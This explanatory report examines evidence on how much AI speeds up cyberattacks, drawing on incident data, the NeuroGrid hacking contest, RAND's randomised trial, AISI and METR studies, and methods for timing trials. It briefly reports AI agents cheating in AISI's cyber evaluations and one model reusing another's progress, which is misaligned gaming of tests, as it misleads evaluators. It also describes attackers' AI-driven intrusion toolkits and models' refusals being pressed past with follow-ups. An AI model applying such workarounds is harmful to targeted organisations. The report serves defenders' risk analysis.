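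Not every series shows acceleration. Mandiant's median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. This is compatible with Unit 42's finding, because dwell time depends on the intruder's patience and the victim's alertness as well as on speed. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans hired as remote IT workers. Both kinds of case had a median of 122 days, and the share of observed groups engaged in espionage doubled from 8% to 16%. A vendor could truthfully have reported that intruders stayed 27% longer in 2025, but that figure would have been as poor a guide to AI's effect as "4x faster". In Kutscher's judgement, 2025 was not the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI".

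### What attackers use AI for

Attackers do use AI. Some of the best evidence comes from Talos, the threat research group at the network company Cisco, which recovered logs of what attackers had typed to AI models. With these logs, researchers don't have to infer AI use from the style of a script. One French-speaking operator had used AI to build a system for harvesting passwords and keys from websites. The system's target list held 9,180 hosts, and he had collected files from 54 of them. Another toolkit, Hephaestus, divided intrusions among more than a dozen AI agents, which carried them out from reconnaissance to a lasting foothold without human help. Its operators broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

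Other users got much less out of it. A bulk emailer spent a good part of his sessions having the AI fix faults its earlier changes had caused. A Brazilian tester had an AI model try about 1.9 million passwords on a website without a successful login. Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines how much AI helps, which is another reason to distrust a single multiplier for all attackers.

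*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, covers far more people. It found that 69% had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement, the step at which breakout time ends. Use of Claude inside victims' networks grew over the year to March 2026, and the share of accounts Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, although better detection may have contributed to that. The ratings measure how worrying an account's activity was, not how long it took.

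ReliaQuest's *How Threat Actors Are Using AI in Real Attacks* (2026) describes an incident in which 60 seconds passed between an attacker's upload of an AI-written web shell (a small program for controlling a web server remotely) and the first reconnaissance command. This was the shortest gap ReliaQuest observed, and the report gives no comparable figure for web shells written by people. A person with a list of commands ready to paste could also start reconnaissance within a minute.

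So there is plenty of evidence that attackers use AI, but almost none about how much time it saves them. If attackers in 2025 used AI mainly to prepare, as the accounts in Anthropic's study suggest, it would have saved them time mainly before the break-in, which is before Unit 42 and CrowdStrike start timing. AI could then have been a minor cause of the faster thefts and still have saved attackers a great deal of work. However, Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, and a tool that an attacker builds with AI beforehand can still speed up the intrusion itself.

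The balance may also have shifted since September 2025, when Unit 42's cases end. Hutchins still regarded AI-automated attacks as extremely rare in September 2026, but the marked rise the NCSC reported dates from the same month.

### Planning with observed times

Vendors can fairly answer most of these objections by saying that a security team has to stop a fast intruder whatever made the intruder fast. Palo Alto Networks' *The Briefing Behind the 2026 Global IR Report* tells executives that they once had days to respond, then hours, and now minutes. This is wrong as a description of attacks in general, since about half of the thefts in Unit 42's data took two days or more. But more than a fifth took less than an hour, and a company has to prepare for those too, because it can't choose how fast its intruders are.

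Hutchins scorns the marketing but uses the figures in much the same way. He uses CrowdStrike's 29-minute average to test whether an organisation can get from the first alert to containment in time. He stresses that this deadline applies to the whole organisation, including whoever has to approve disconnecting a machine. If containment takes 30 minutes, even an instant alert comes too late to stop a criminal moving at the average speed.

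Defenders can use observed times like these without a multiplier or a theory about AI. On Unit 42's figures, between 19% and 25% of thefts in 2024 would have finished before the manufacturer's three-hour response, compared with between 25% and 50% in 2025. That is a sound reason to respond faster, and it is much more informative than "4x". Even the extremes of those ranges would mean only 2.6 times as many successful thefts. The 72 minutes already include whatever help the attackers had from AI, so a defender who divides them by four to allow for AI counts the same effect twice.

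The sample's limits still apply, and observed times describe only the period they come from. A defender planning for 2027 needs a forecast, which depends on the cause. If stolen access tokens produced the quick thefts of 2025, companies could slow such thefts by making tokens expire sooner, and the acceleration might level off once most criminals had adopted the method. If AI produced them, each stronger model could shorten the times again. Unit 42's records can't separate these possibilities because they don't show which attackers had AI.

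## What have direct comparisons with and without AI found?

The organisers of a competition or trial know who used AI, but investigators of real break-ins usually don't. The largest comparison of this kind is NeuroGrid, a contest Hack The Box ran in November 2025 between 120 AI teams and 958 human teams. Its 36 challenges were "capture the flag" puzzles, in which teams solve a problem to find a hidden string of text and submit it as proof. They covered nine subjects, from forensics to secure programming, at four levels of difficulty. On the AI teams, agents worked on the challenges under human supervision.

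Hack The Box reports in its briefing that AI teams were 43% faster overall and 312% faster among the top 5% of teams. Their speed advantage was larger among higher-ranked teams, but their advantage in the share of challenges solved was smaller.

| Teams compared | Speed of AI teams | S | Solve rate of AI teams ÷ solve rate of human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43% faster | 1.43 | 3.2 |
| Middle tiers (top 25%) | 40–70% faster | 1.4–1.7 | 2.84 |
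| Top 10% | 186% faster | 2.86 | 2.3 |
| Top 5% | 312% faster | 4.12 | 1.69 |

The speed comparison uses the median time among teams that solved each challenge, so it leaves out teams that tried and failed. The method note doesn't explain how the company combined the 36 medians into one percentage or when the clock started for each challenge.

### Faster, or marginally slower?

Help Net Security reported that, across all solving teams in the same competition, AI teams were "marginally slower on average". Hack The Box said in its press release that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) says the comparison was with similar human-only teams. In a blog post, Hack The Box gives the 12.5% figure a few lines below a 1.4x gain "across all teams" and doesn't discuss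 how the two are related.

Those two figures can both be right, since weak teams may lose time with AI while others save it. "Marginally slower" and "43% faster" both describe all solving teams, so they are harder to reconcile. They are most likely different averages. If a few teams' agents got stuck for a day, the mean time would rise but the median would barely change.

The mix of challenges could also explain the discrepancy. Suppose human teams need three hours for an easy challenge and 15 for a hard one, while AI teams need two and ten, so S is 1.5 for both. If 90% of the human teams' solutions are to the easy challenge, they average 4.2 hours per solution. If only 60% of the AI teams' solutions are, they average 5.2 hours and look 24% slower. NeuroGrid's results suggest a similar difference in mix, since the AI teams' solve rate was 2.4 times the human teams' on the easiest challenges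 but 3.89 times on medium ones. Hack The Box may have had this effect in mind when it advised readers not to dismiss AI's speed "based on aggregate totals alone".

The press release also presents the speed-up as a gain in output, claiming "up to 4.1x more output for elite teams". SecurityBrief accordingly reported that AI teams overall completed up to 1.4 times more tasks. Hack The Box's solve rates contradict both statements. A top AI team could solve 4.1 times as many challenges as a top human team only if the human team solved fewer than nine of the 36. The best human team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32.

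### Which teams, and which clock

NeuroGrid, which Hack The Box calls a controlled comparison, controlled the challenges and the time limit but let teams choose whether to enter with AI. People who already had a working hacking agent in November 2025 were probably keener than the average entrant. Many of the human teams seem to have barely taken part, since 54% of those that attempted a challenge solved none, compared with about 27% of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one, AI's advantage in solve rate drops from 3.2 to 1.7, although a different averaging method may explain part of the drop. The briefing also doesn't explain how the organisers made sure that human-only teams used no AI, and any that did use it would have made AI's effect look smaller.

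Results also depend on skill in using AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of a live contest, found that people with little competition knowledge but strong AI skills achieved competitive scores, while people with moderate competition knowledge who were new to AI solved few challenges. The NeuroGrid teams that chose AI presumably knew how to use it, so their results reflect that skill as well as the AI itself. Real attackers also choose whether to use AI, so NeuroGrid may resemble criminal practice in this respect, but it can't show how much faster a given attacker would become by adopting AI.

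The way solve times were measured may also have favoured AI teams. In its yearly contests, Hack The Box counts solve time from the start of the event. If it did the same in NeuroGrid, each solve time also includes time spent on other challenges, meals and sleep. For example, a team that solves four one-hour challenges in sequence records times of one, two, three and four hours, with a median of two and a half hours. A team that runs four agents at once, each taking an hour, records a median of one hour. S is then 2.5, although no agent worked faster than the people. In an earlier contest on the same platform, Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes. Anthropic attributes this partly to several copies working on different challenges.

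The 4.1x figure for elite teams is based on few competitors. If Hack The Box ranked the AI and human teams separately, the top 5% consisted of six AI teams and about 48 human ones, so each AI median came from at most six recorded times. Adding or removing one very fast team could change the result considerably.

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, a later brief, reports results from the yearly contests. The median solve came 1,564 minutes after the start in 2024, 978 in 2025 and 827 in 2026, a 1.89-fold speed-up over two years. The company acknowledges that the challenges, competitors and tools all changed and that the data can't isolate a cause, yet it recommends treating AI as "a leading accelerator". About 80% of the fall came between 2024 and 2025. In 2026, accounts registered as AI agents submitted 4.2% of the solutions, though people may also have used AI through ordinary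 accounts. Like the yearly breakout times, these figures could reflect either a large or a small effect of AI.

Hack The Box's best-known piece of advice is "Model this multiplier into red-team threat scenarios" (a red team plays the attacker in an exercise). The multiplier is from the accompanying statement that AI adversaries operate at "2–3x your team's baseline output", and is not the 43% or 4.1x figure. That statement appears in a part of the briefing about solve rates, so a security chief who uses it to model attackers as two to three times *faster* has mistaken a success rate for a speed. The statement also changes the baseline from other puzzle teams to the reader's own staff. The NeuroGrid competition compared puzzle teams with each other, and included neither the reader's staff nor the criminals who might attack them. For speed, Hack The Box recommends only that companies assume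 shorter response windows, without specifying how much shorter.

### Timing only those who finish

Leaving out the teams that failed can badly distort a speed-up figure, even when the groups with and without AI are equally skilled. Suppose we could watch the same five people attempt a challenge both without AI and with it, with an eight-hour limit each time.

| Person | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
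| Ana | 2 h | 1 h |
| Ben | 4 h | 2 h |
| Carla | not finished after 8 h | 5 h |
| Dev | not finished after 8 h | 6 h |
| Elif | not finished after 8 h | 7 h |
| Median of those who finished | 3 h | 5 h |

AI helps all five. Ana and Ben work twice as fast, and the other three finish a challenge they couldn't finish without it. But the median time among finishers rises from three hours to five, because the three extra finishers are slow and weren't counted in the median without AI. Someone who timed only finishers would conclude that AI slows people down.

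Counting only finishers can also make AI seem to speed people up when it hasn't. If AI misleads slow people so badly that they give up, the median time among finishers falls even though nobody worked faster. Similarly, thefts look faster when defenders stop the slowest ones.

In NeuroGrid, AI's advantage in solve rate was largest across all teams and smallest among the top teams. Additional slow finishers should therefore have been most common among the weaker AI teams, which could make AI's speed advantage appear to grow with rank even if AI helped every team equally. This could also explain some of the 12.5% by which the lower-performing teams were slower. Hack The Box concludes that the speed advantage "scales sharply with expertise", which may be partly true because skilled people notice sooner when an agent is wasting time. But the published medians aren't enough to separate the effect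 of expertise from the effect of leaving out failures.

### RAND's randomised trial

The trial by Aguirre and colleagues removes the self-selection by giving AI to a random half of its 157 participants. RAND ran it for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants, divided into novices and technical people, worked through three attack chains that involved network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting weaknesses. Those with AI used models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

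Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial's results are consistent with no speed-up, but also with larger speed-ups than it measured.

The study found a clearer pattern in what people completed, though the evidence was limited. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices' gains were largest on the first questions of a chain. RAND calls this "onboarding", meaning that AI helped more by giving people enough basic skill or motivation to start than by improving their work throughout.

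The two speed figures can be biased despite random assignment because they cover only finishers. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but AI then influences who finishes. If 18 more novices in every hundred complete the easiest chain because of AI, they are probably among the weaker ones, and their slow times lower the measured speed-up. The speed-up for novices who would have finished without AI could therefore be greater than 2.2. The completion rates don't have this problem because they count everybody.

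Refusals also slowed the AI users. Half of them had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those, or about a fifth of all AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. The measured speed-ups include that delay. A criminal with a model that doesn't refuse might gain more, though perhaps not if finding the model took days.

Novices gained the most speed in RAND's results, while the best teams gained the most in Hack The Box's NeuroGrid. A low-ranked team in a hacking competition may still know far more than a RAND novice, which weakens the contrast. Both sets of speed figures also cover only those who finished, and RAND's are statistically uncertain. Risk modellers shouldn't assume from this evidence that AI speeds up beginners more than experts, or the reverse.

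### When the baseline group can't finish

RAND then gave the same challenges to newer AI without a human team. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), reports that Claude Code, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved every challenge in under an hour. Solving them all cost less than US$20 in computing. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in mainly when a process froze.

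The earlier participants had eight hours, and on the harder challenges they almost all failed. Their task time is therefore censored, meaning that we know only that it exceeds eight hours. Dividing eight by one to report that AI is now eight times faster would treat the time limit as the time they needed to finish.

The speed-up S is more than 9 for someone who would have finished in nine hours without AI, and more than 160 for someone who would have needed a month of full-time work (about 160 hours). For someone who would never have finished, S is undefined because there is no time without AI to compare against. Statistical methods can use censored times, but they can't supply a finishing time for a person who would never have finished. A ratio calculated from the few people who did finish would describe only the most able participants.

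The baseline includes people who had chatbots and still failed on the harder challenges, so part of the difference is between two generations of AI. The follow-up also measured an agent working almost alone, whereas the trial measured people with an assistant.

For these challenges, the more useful finding is that an unskilled person can now do something they couldn't do before. A threat model can represent this by adding such people to the list of capable attackers, because multiplying the speed of existing attackers would miss them.

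The agents' times also need some caution. Sperisen and colleagues observed one model saving time and money by using progress that another model had already made on a target. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. An agent that uses another model's progress or a loophole may finish in minutes, but that time doesn't show how long the intended attack would have taken. RAND's targets also had no active defenders, so agents didn't need to work slowly or quietly to avoid detection. These problems don't make the old baseline valid, since most people couldn't solve the harder challenges even on passive targets.

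### How quickly a measured figure expires

RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026 and the follow-up on 25 June. The trial measured people using chatbots from 2025, and the follow-up reflected what AI could do in April 2026. The figures of 2.2 and 1.4 therefore already described older AI when they were published. The trial's results were accurate for the models it tested, and a reader who knows which models those were can allow for their age.

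The safeguards in the trial are also out of date. In July, AISI found that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, performed similarly to Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow cyber tasks. It came out about four months after Opus 4.6, which was released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released about seven months before it, in November 2025. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computers doesn't have to get each request past the developer's monitoring.

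Official testers have newer timed results, but these don't measure speed-up. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, is estimated to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the others.

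By February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would more than triple in the eight months between the chatbots of August 2025 and the agents of April 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded that trend.

A horizon doesn't measure how long the model takes. A model that succeeds at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes might need two minutes or two hours for each, so readers can't calculate S from its horizon. Still, AISI provides expert times, the half of the ratio that most published speed-ups lack. If it also published the models' working times on the same tasks, readers could at least compare an agent with an expert working alone.

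AISI's test is also becoming too easy for stronger models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without that limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. RAND had the opposite problem, because its test was too hard for the people taking it. In a separate post, AISI argues that tests with modest computing limits understate what agents can do in general. An agent's timed result therefore also depends on how much computing its user was willing to pay for.

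AISI's list of posts in late November included no newer trial that timed people attacking with and without AI. Despite its age, RAND's trial is still the closest match to the question a defender would ask.

### How fast people think they are

Timing people is expensive, so many claims about how much AI speeds up work rely on people's own estimates, which can be far off. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates in a preregistered study of 1,237 people. Of these, 401 predicted how long a series of tasks would take, and the other 836 did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o. The 24 tasks were short ones, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or summarising an article.

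People expected AI to save them about 68 seconds per task, but measured times showed no overall difference. People predicted their times without AI accurately on average, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than they had predicted. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks, and it saved a statistically significant amount of time on three of the 24 tasks when each was analysed separately. On a logic problem, people took nearly two minutes longer with AI because they had to work through a long and confusing answer.

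AI also made the work feel easier, by 0.61 points on a seven-point effort scale. The researchers suggest that people may mistake reduced effort for saved time. Familiarity with AI didn't make the predictions more accurate.

The study counted only good answers, but this is a much smaller concern here than in NeuroGrid because it excluded only 6.3% of the answers from people working alone and 4.0% from those with AI. Its main limitation is that the tasks take only a minute or two, so writing a request to a chatbot uses up much of the possible time saving. The result has little bearing on an agent that works for hours without supervision. The study also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

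METR's controlled trial in early 2025 found the same illusion in experts doing longer work. It involved 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks averaging about two hours each. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had reduced their time by 20%, but it had actually increased their time by 19%. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison suspected that people need considerable practice before AI makes them much more productive, which could explain the slowdown but not why the developers failed to notice it.

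The 19% figure is now out of date. In a second study, which began in August 2025, METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first study (S = 1.22) and by 4% for new recruits (S = 1.04). The uncertainty ranges of both estimates include a small slowdown. METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, because the developers who expected the most from AI often refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without it.

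Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that, by their own estimate, AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand, so these cases of S = 10 are missing from the data. Another developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Any new trial of attackers could have the same problem, since hackers who rely on agents may not want to spend eight hours without one.

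Surveys avoid that difficulty but again rely on people's own perceptions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their output only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR expected this gap because people with a fast tool take on extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group surveyed, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

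We can't correct self-reported speed-ups by subtracting the programmers' 40-point error from early 2025, because models have improved enormously since then and people may now be better or worse at judging the models' effect. METR knows of only one study that compared estimates with measured times for the same people and the same quantity, which is its own trial from early 2025. If a criminal or a penetration tester reports working three times faster with AI, the claim is evidence that AI feels useful to them, but it is weak evidence of how much faster they work.

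METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anybody to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, it randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

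METR compared the time needed to reach a given result, so it could calculate a ratio without anyone finishing the task. But the baseline is an older AI model, so the 1.8 ratio measures the gain from upgrading rather than the whole effect of AI. That gain may be more relevant to a defender whose incident records already include attackers using last year's models. However, METR measured it on a programming task, and an attacker's gain could be quite different.

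## What would a study have to measure and publish?

Aguirre and colleagues and Hack The Box timed people on hacking challenges, not on researching a company they meant to attack. Researchers who wanted to support "40% faster recon" would have to begin with their estimand, the exact quantity they set out to estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines for trials of AI access, includes a good test of whether they have one. They should be able to put their result into a single sentence that names the people and the task, the AI, the size of the effect and its margin of error, the comparison and the period. For reconnaissance, the sentence might read:

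> In March 2027, penetration testers with two to five years' experience profiled mid-sized manufacturers. Access to a named AI agent cut the time to a complete profile by 40% (95% interval 14% to 58%), compared with search engines and standard scanning tools.

A change to almost any part of that sentence could change the 40%.

### Attackers, targets and tools

Researchers can't recruit extortion gangs, so they have to choose stand-ins. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of AI access and found that these trials use students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints differ from those of real attackers. Working penetration testers are a closer match than students for a gang that extorts manufacturers. To make a claim about beginners, a study would need a second group of participants.

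A study should also include several target companies and randomly assign each tester one to research, because a speed-up measured on one company might depend on how much its staff post online. Yu and colleagues studied 40 penetration testers on a single network, which they list as a limitation.

A study has to report the AI's name, version and date, along with the tools connected to it. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was planning a cybersecurity study when the model began to refuse more requests after an update. If that happens halfway through a trial, the early and late participants have used different products. A developer can prevent this by giving researchers a frozen version. Otherwise, the researchers have to report the result as the effect of a changing system over the months of the trial.

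The baseline is the easiest part to get wrong, because attackers automated much of their reconnaissance long before chatbots. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that operate existing tools, such as Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and theHarvester, which collects email addresses. Testers in both groups should therefore have such tools.

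A biology trial is a good example to follow. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The group without AI could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, but the researchers blocked AI models on the laptops they supplied and on the network. The group with AI could use the same websites, plus AI models with the safety classifiers switched off.

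Even that baseline is getting harder to maintain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines now include AI, so the comparison group is exposed to it too. If researchers remove the AI answers from the search results, they measure what an agent adds to search without AI, but few attackers still work that way. If they leave the answers in, they measure what an agent adds to AI-assisted search. Both comparisons are reasonable, and a trial with three groups could make both, but it would need 50% more participants.

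### When is reconnaissance finished?

Researching a company has no definite end point, unlike cracking a password. People stop when they feel they know enough, and software stops at a point its designers chose. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a profiling tool that usually stopped after two to five sources. If one stops after three sources and the other after twelve, the difference in their times is a poor measure of speed.

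Researchers need to define the end of the task in the same way for every tester. For example, they could invent a manufacturer, with a website, staff profiles and some internet-facing machines, and plant 40 facts that an attacker would want, such as the format of its email addresses, the names of the payroll staff and the version of its remote-access software. A tester would finish when their saved notes first contained at least 32 of the 40 facts and no more than two false claims. The researchers should publish those thresholds before the trial starts, because if they chose them afterwards, they could try several and keep whichever gave the largest speed-up.

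Testing on a real company that agreed to take part would be more realistic, but nobody would have a complete list of what there was to find. Yu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by pooling participants' findings. They split every report into separate claims, removed duplicates and accepted a claim only if there was evidence for it and it added something new. The accepted claims from all 40 people and one autonomous run of an AI agent formed a catalogue of 128 findings. Two experts independently graded the severity of each finding. The two agreed on 115, and a third expert helped settle the rest. A pooled list omits whatever nobody found, so it makes everyone look more thorough than they were.

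Yu and colleagues checked participants' claims and rejected 25.5% of the AI group's 411. Their published averages imply that they rejected about 19% of the other group's 139. One AI-assisted report attributed stolen passwords to the wrong machine. Without the checks, the AI group would have appeared to find 3.0 times as much as the other group instead of 2.7 times. Graders in a reconnaissance trial also shouldn't know which group a list came from, since participants can hardly be kept from knowing whether they have AI.

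Few researchers have measured errors in this kind of work. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies on AI for open-source intelligence (research from public information) and related investigations, and found no standard benchmark. More than 20 of the studies listed invented facts as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete system for such research produced them. It found a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce.

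Errors can cancel a gain in speed. Suppose testers without AI take ten hours to list 50 of a company's machines and get two wrong, while testers with AI take six hours and get 15 wrong. The AI group finishes in 40% less time. But if an attacker later wastes 20 minutes on each wrong entry, the totals are 10 hours 40 minutes without AI and 11 hours with it.

In other attacks, errors matter little. Heiding and colleagues' tool could research a person and write the email for about four cents, so an attacker who sent a few emails based on the wrong person's profile would lose almost nothing. Researchers should therefore publish the errors separately rather than combine them into one adjusted speed-up, so that a risk modeller can weight them to suit the attack.

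### Half an hour on LinkedIn

A demonstration published by Huq and Sancho, of the security company Trend Micro, is a good test case. They used a commercial scraping service to collect the public LinkedIn posts and pictures of a company's senior staff. AI models then analysed the pictures, wrote a profile of each person, suggested topics that would interest them and drafted tailored emails. An AI coding assistant built a fake product website to go with the emails, and the whole process took less than 30 minutes.

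The half hour includes the emails and the website, which belong to the step after reconnaissance, and Huq and Sancho give no separate time for the profiles. They also don't state how many people they profiled, so a reader can't work out the time per person. They didn't score the profiles for accuracy, although they could have checked the ones from their own employer, which was among the companies they profiled.

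Huq and Sancho made no human comparison. They write only that such a process would once have taken "many man-hours". The speed-up S is at least 10 if that means five hours and at least 100 if it means 50.

The half hour also leaves out just over 24 hours that one researcher spent building the tool. Whether that matters depends on how often an attacker uses the tool. Suppose a person needs eight hours to do the same work for one company by hand. For a single victim, building and using the tool takes 24.5 hours, so S is about 0.3. For four victims, S is 1.2, and for a hundred it is nearly 11. The tool would make a gang that attacks many companies much faster, but a spy interested in only one might finish sooner by hand, unless somebody else had already shared a finished tool.

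Heiding and colleagues did time people, though on a small scale. They wrote four profiles themselves, taking an average of 23 minutes 27 seconds for each profile and 10 minutes 10 seconds for the email. When their tool did the work and a person corrected it, the person spent 2 minutes 41 seconds on both. They call this "about 92% faster", meaning that it took about 92% less time, so S is 12.5. For the profile alone, the person's time fell to 65 seconds, so S is nearly 22.

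These are savings in labour, since the 65 seconds exclude the tool's running time. Heiding and colleagues also graded the tool's profiles: 88% were accurate and sufficient, 8% described the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described somebody else. These figures may overstate the tool's performance, because the people it profiled had already supplied their university and field of study. The baseline is also weak, with only four profiles, all by the tool's own makers, and the models date from 2024. Even so, the comparison is better evidence about speed than the half-hour figure, because it includes the human time.

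### People who run out of time

In a trial with an eight-hour limit, some testers won't finish, so their times will be censored. Leaving these testers out gives misleading results, as it did in the earlier example of Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Elif.

A survival curve avoids this by counting everyone. At each moment, it shows the share of people who are still working.

| Hours since the start | Still working without AI | Still working with AI |
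|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 6 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 8 | 3 of 5 | none |

With AI, more than half of the group has finished by hour five, so the median is five hours. Without AI, the curve never falls to half, so the median is more than eight hours. The researchers can report that S at the median is more than 1.6 without guessing when Carla would have finished.

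The other common summary is the average time up to a fixed limit, which statisticians call the restricted mean. It counts each unfinished task as eight hours. Without AI, the five people average (2 + 4 + 8 + 8 + 8)/5 = 6 hours, and with AI they average (1 + 2 + 5 + 6 + 7)/5 = 4.2 hours. AI therefore cuts the average by 1.8 hours, or 30%.

That 30% depends on the time limit. If the organisers had stopped everyone after four hours, the averages would have been 3.6 hours without AI and 3 hours with it, a saving of 17%, even though Ana and Ben both worked twice as fast with AI. An average like this can't be interpreted unless the researchers publish the limit with it, and it shouldn't be used as S in a risk model.

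Researchers can estimate S by fitting a statistical model to the logarithms of the times, entering each unfinished task as "longer than eight hours". The simplest version assumes that AI divides everybody's time by the same factor. Researchers can check this assumption by comparing the two survival curves. If it holds, one curve is a copy of the other stretched along the time axis.

The safer way to handle people who give up is to count them as unfinished until the time limit. In Yu and colleagues' study, 13 of the 20 testers with AI got into the internal network, while one tester stopped after accepting the AI's assessment that no viable attack remained. Recording the moment of giving up as a finishing time would count a failure as a fast success. The usual survival methods also introduce an error, because they assume that people who leave early would have done as well as those who stayed.

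### How many people would it take?

Some people take several times as long as others over the same task, with or without AI, and a trial has to be large enough for the effect of AI to stand out from those differences. Researchers usually compare the logarithms of the times, which turns a ratio into a difference: ln(old time) − ln(new time) = ln S. The number of people needed in each group is then

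n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / (ln S)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the log times within a group, which measures how much people differ. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Heiding and colleagues describe both levels as standards they follow.

Nobody has published σ for reconnaissance, so σ = 1 is an assumption. It means that if a typical person takes 4 hours, about two thirds of people take between 1.5 and 11 hours. For S = 1.4, ln S is 0.336, and the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.113, or 139 people per group after rounding up.

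| True effect | ln S | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| S = 1.1 | 0.095 | 1,727 |
| S = 1.4 ("40% faster" as a rate) | 0.336 | 139 |
| S = 1.67 ("40% faster" as time saved) | 0.511 | 61 |
| S = 4 | 1.386 | 9 |

The two readings of "40% faster" therefore need trials of very different sizes. Because the formula squares ln S, an effect half as large on the log scale needs four times as many people. The required group size is also sensitive to σ. If σ were 1.5, S = 1.4 would need 312 people per group. The nine people for S = 4 are a bare minimum, since one unusually fast person can change the result in a group that small.

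Most trials are too small to detect a speed-up of 1.4. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants. With two groups of 55 and σ = 1, a trial of that size can reliably detect only speed-ups of about 1.7 or more. If such a trial showed no significant effect, a defender would learn very little about whether AI makes reconnaissance 40% quicker.

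For new claims about AI's impact, the *Principles and Guidelines* recommend lowering the risk of a false positive from 5% to 0.5%, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. This would multiply the required sample size by about 1.7, so detecting S = 1.4 would take 236 people per group. The stricter standard makes sense for a scientific claim but suits a defender less, because a defender is also harmed when a trial misses a real speed-up. The full range of values that fit the data would be more useful to a defender.

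That range can be wide. A trial with 61 people per group that found a 40% time saving would have a 95% interval from 14% to 58%, which is the interval used in the model sentence about manufacturers. Narrowing the interval to roughly 35–45% would take about 1,100 people per group. A precise-looking "40%" therefore either comes from a very large trial or was published without its margin of error.

All these numbers hold only if everyone finishes. If 30% of people are likely to run out of time, a cautious researcher would divide each number by 0.7, which raises 139 to 199. The extra recruits make up for the lost information, but the researchers still have to include the unfinished tasks in the analysis.

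A study needs fewer people if each person works both with and without AI, because it can then compare each person with themselves. SRI, an American research institute, planned to make this kind of comparison in hacking experiments on cognitive biases. It wrote two versions of each challenge, with similar aims but enough differences to limit what people could carry over, and varied the order between groups. If people's log times with and without AI have a correlation of 0.5, a study would need about 70 people in total for S = 1.4, instead of 278. However, a tester who has watched an AI agent research one company may copy its methods by hand on the next. *Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints*, which draws on five such studies, lists these training effects among the main difficulties, along with realism and giving people enough time to finish.

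### From the laboratory to real attacks

A measured uplift can be useful even if the study isn't fully realistic, because some differences between the laboratory and the real world matter much less for reconnaissance than for other steps. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity trial took a harsher view, telling Paskov and colleagues that "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift".

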